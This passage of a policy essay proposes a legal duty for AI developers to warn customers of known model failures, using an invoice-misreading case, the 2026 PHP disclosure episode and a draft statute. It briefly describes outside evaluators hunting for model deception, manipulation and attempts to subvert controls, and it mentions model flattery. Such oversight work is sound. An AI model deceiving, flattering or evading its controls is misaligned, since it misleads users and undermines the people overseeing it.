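A numerical threshold is easy to apply but hard to choose. The invoice model's accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 97.6 per cent, so a rule triggered by a five-percentage-point fall would miss the fault. A rule triggered by a doubling of errors would catch it, since errors rose sixfold, but it would also catch a rise from one error in a million to two.

A better test is what a customer would do with the news. A failure would be serious enough to disclose if a sensible customer, in some recognisable group of the product's users, would respond by checking past work, using the product differently or protecting someone else. Businesses that pay invoices would certainly recheck the totals. The test leaves out facts that a customer could use only to negotiate the price, which answers the English objection about bad bargains.

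The test is vaguer than a numerical threshold, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a small fault meets it. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a threshold for each main feature. For example, they could promise to report any month in which the model misreads more than 1 per cent of totals.

### Who hears, and what the notice contains

A developer should email a named contact at each customer that uses the affected feature, and show a notice in the product. A status page alone would not help the wholesaler, which has no reason to check one.

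The notice also has to be usable. When the PHP fixes came out in October 2026, website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An adequate notice in the invoice case could be short:

> Since 1 March our model has misread about 24 in every 1,000 totals on scanned invoices, up from 4. The fault does not affect invoices sent as text files. Please check the totals on scanned invoices processed since 1 March, and check new ones by hand until we write again. We do not yet know the cause.

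Some customers get the model inside another company's product. If the wholesaler uses accounting software built on the model, the developer may not know that the wholesaler exists. The duty would then have to bind the software company too, or the warning would not reach the wholesaler. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can do little more than post a public notice.

### The deadline

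Many statutes require notice "without undue delay", which leaves a court to decide later what was undue. A fixed period is clearer, but how useful the duty is depends largely on the length of the period. In the invoice case, the wholesaler can blame the developer's silence only for losses that occurred after notice was due.

| Time allowed for the first notice | Date due | Wholesaler's loss after that date |
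|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 13 March | $28,000 |
| 14 days | 24 March | $17,000 |
| 30 days | 9 April | $1,000 |
| 90 days, as in Colorado's repealed law | 8 June | Nothing, because the repair came first |

Under a short deadline, the engineers will have to report what the fault does before they know what causes it. English hospitals must report the known facts first and the rest later, and three days is enough for a first notice like that.

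No deadline for giving notice would have prevented the wholesaler from losing $9,000 between 1 and 10 March, because nobody at the developer knew of the fault then. A notice would still help the wholesaler find the wrong payments and ask suppliers to return the money.

### When security is a reason to wait

A warning about a security weakness also reaches attackers, so the duty has to allow some delay. The PHP flaws show both why developers want secrecy and how it can fail.

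On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take control of a server running PHP. It had the same underlying cause as the problem found in 2024, and OpenAI reported that cause on the same day. The PHP team made the fix its top priority and kept the matter secret, planning to publish on 22 October. It gave the fix to software distributors in advance so that their users could update at once.

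The secret held for ten weeks, until the reference numbers of two flaws began to circulate online on 20 October. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that the video kept spreading after Calif deleted it. The PHP team could not release the fixes immediately because it was still packaging them. Early on 21 October, by the foundation's account, the distributor Chainguard published software containing the repair, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited. The PHP team released the fixes later that day, one day early, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Chainguard did not respond to a request for comment.

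Some attackers seem to have known about the flaws before the fixes came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to use them to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released. Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look, and many users are slow to install it. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive one.

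PHP's developers give their software away and cannot install repairs for its users. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can repair it for every customer in one step, as Microsoft did with Copilot. After that, secrecy protects customers only if the same attack works on other products. The duty could therefore let a developer delay a warning while it would help attackers more than customers, but require one once the developer has made the repair, an attack has begun or the news has leaked.

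Permission to delay disclosure also needs an outer limit, because engineers could disagree about a repair for years. Ninety days from the August report would have given the PHP team until 9 November, more time than it used. A developer could ask an outside body for more time, and would have to record its reasons when it decided to wait, so that it could not later describe embarrassment as a security concern. It would have no security reason to delay telling customers about misread invoice totals, because that information would be of almost no use to attackers.

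### Whether the contract can exclude the duty

If developers could exclude the duty in their standard terms, nearly all of them would, since those terms already disclaim any promise of accuracy. If nobody could exclude it, a hospital group that preferred daily error figures to individual notices could not agree to receive those instead. A sensible compromise would let the parties replace the duty only by individually negotiating a clause that sets out what the developer will report instead, and ticking a box online would not count as negotiation.

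The limit on liability matters as much as an outright exclusion. If the wholesaler pays $400 a month and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, it can recover at most $4,800 of a $28,000 loss. A developer that expects a warning to drive customers away might then find silence cheaper. But removing the limit in every case could ruin a developer that made one clerical mistake affecting thousands of customers. *Unigard* suggests a way to separate the cases. The limit would apply to an honest mistake, but not if the developer deliberately kept quiet or had no system for giving notice.

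### The remedy

Cancelling the contract, the traditional insurance remedy, would return a few hundred dollars in fees. Damages for the losses that a timely notice would have prevented would be a much better remedy. The wholesaler would have to show that it would have acted on the notice, and subtract the cost of doing so. If checking totals by hand from 13 March to 10 April would have cost $8,000, a timely notice would have saved it $20,000. If its staff had ignored the developer's last six notices, it might recover nothing.

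Damages work badly for small losses. A shop that scans 100 invoices a month and loses $60 to two extra errors will not sue. A regulator's penalty, or an automatic refund of the month's fees, would give the developer a reason to care about such customers. The law should also provide that a notice is not an admission of fault, as EU law does for reports of serious incidents. Otherwise, cautious lawyers would remove most of what customers need from each notice.

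### A duty to keep a working notice system

A lighter duty would punish a developer only for having no system for passing on bad news, a failing that the court in *Unigard* was ready to treat as bad faith. The system might consist of a log of reported faults, a list of which customers use which features, and a named person who decides within a set time which faults customers need to know about and records the reasons.

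A court could easily check whether such a system existed. The duty would also discourage testing less, because it would burden a developer that found many faults only slightly more than one that found few.

Under this system, a developer can follow an excellent procedure and still not tell customers about a failure. In the invoice case, a log entry reading "10 March: repair planned, no notice needed" might be enough to comply. The system therefore works better as a minimum for every developer, combined with a specific duty to give notice of serious failures.

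### Who checks

A customer cannot tell whether a silent developer has nothing to report or is hiding its faults. Courts can order a developer to hand over its records, but only after a customer suspects enough to sue. Since October 2026, two developers have let outsiders work inside their companies, mainly to assess whether their models are dangerous.

Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports,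 but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The terms of a review METR published in November were less favourable. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR still recorded a disagreement. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

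Removing parts of a report makes its results hard to check. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the parts missing from a METR report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply them and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides each request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove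 non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the limits on its work.

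These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agrees but is glad that OpenAI ran the pilot at all, since nobody was forcing it to. The terms are better than June's, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

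Under the published terms, none of these teams has the job of checking whether customers have heard about known faults, and a misread invoice would be far outside Transluce's subject. The limits on publication would also be a problem, because a fault that a developer has kept quiet about is non-public information, and a right to remove such information would cover exactly what customers need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. The wholesaler would keep paying wrong totals during that time.

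An auditor of a notice duty would need much less access than METR has. It could sample, say, 60 of the 600 faults in the developer's log, compare each decision with the written reasons, and publish how many serious faults it found and how many had led to a notice, without revealing any secrets. The auditor would also need the power to tell a regulator about an unreported fault, much as the Cyber Resilience Act lets national cybersecurity teams warn users when a manufacturer fails to do so.

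The independence of an auditor of notices would matter too. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. The same conditions would suit the auditor.

### A draft

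A duty built from these choices might read as follows:

1. A developer must keep a working system for recording reported failures, deciding which of them matter to customers and sending notices.
2. A developer knows of a failure when a person whose job includes assessing failures has good reason to believe in it, or would have had good reason but for choosing not to look.
3. Within three days of knowing, the developer must warn the customers affected, if a sensible customer among them would check past work, use the product differently or protect someone else.
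4. The warning must give the dates, the kind of work, the size of the effect and the steps to take. The developer must report the cause and the repair when it knows them.
5. The developer may delay a security warning while it would help attackers more than customers, but not after a repair, an attack or a leak, and not beyond 90 days unless the regulator agrees.
6. The developer must pay for losses that a timely warning would have prevented. A contractual limit on liability does not apply if the developer deliberately kept quiet or had no working system.
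7. The parties may replace these rules only in an individually negotiated clause that sets out what the developer will report instead.
8. An independent auditor must examine the developer's records each year, publish the number of serious failures known and disclosed, and tell the regulator about any that the developer should have disclosed.

### The invoice case under each body of law

The wholesaler has an ordinary online subscription at $400 a month.

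| Body of law | Reasoning | What the wholesaler gets |
|---|---|---|
| English insurance rule | The duty to volunteer facts does not continue during the contract and revives only at renewal | Nothing, or at most April's $400 if the contract renewed on 1 April |
| *Unigard* | The developer could give notice far more cheaply than customers could find the fault, and the wholesaler can prove a financial loss | Most of the $30,000, if a court extended the reasoning beyond reinsurance |
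| *Bates* | An online subscription is not a relational contract, so a court would not imply a term about known bugs | Nothing |
| *Callow* | Silence alone is not dishonest, unless the developer had created a false belief, for instance by announcing that the update read invoices better | Nothing without such an announcement |
| Section 10 of the Restatement | The fault injured nobody and damaged no property | Nothing |
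| EU statutes | Reading invoices is not a high-risk use, and the fault is not a security incident or a data breach | No warning and no damages; revised documentation if it built its own tool on the model |
| The drafted duty | The developer knew on 10 March and had to give notice by 13 March | $20,000, which is $28,000 less the cost of checking by hand |

*Unigard* is the only authority that helps the wholesaler, and a court would have to extend it a long way. The contract in that case had a notice clause, and the court was deciding whether a reinsurer could refuse to pay, not whether to award damages for silence. The wholesaler might also sue over the misreadings, since an English supplier of services must use reasonable care. But that claim would be for careless work, not silence, and the standard terms would probably limit it to $4,800.

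Small changes in the facts would alter these results even if the developer had behaved in the same way. If the model had misread doses on scanned prescriptions, section 10 would probably have required a warning. If it had ranked job applicants and the events had happened in 2028, Article 20 of the AI Act could have applied. A seven-year contract with heavy investment by the wholesaler might have qualified as relational, though even that is doubtful after *Svella*.

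### Failures that fall through every rule

The invoice fault is one of a larger group of failures that no existing rule clearly requires a developer to disclose to an ordinary subscriber. The drafted duty would require developers to disclose some of them.

| Failure | Would the drafted duty require a warning? |
|---|---|
| A fall in quality that costs customers only money | Yes |
| A fault that the developer has already repaired, when the wrong results remain in customers' files | Yes, because customers would check past work |
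| A weakness in a hosted product that no attacker is known to have used | Yes, once the developer has made the repair |
| Flattery that encourages bad business decisions | Yes, but people who trust the flattery may ignore the warning |
| A financial fault in a free model that customers run on their own computers | No, because there is no contract with the developer |
| A financial fault that the developer carelessly failed to find | No, though the developer must still have a working system for handling reports |
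| The news that a rival's model is better or cheaper | No |

The draft leaves out the rival's model on purpose, but its omission of faults the developer carelessly misses is harder to defend. If the developer had never tested the update on scanned invoices and had learned of the errors only on 10 April, the wholesaler would have lost about $40,000 and could claim none of it under the draft. Covering that loss would require developers to look for problems as well as disclose the ones they know about.
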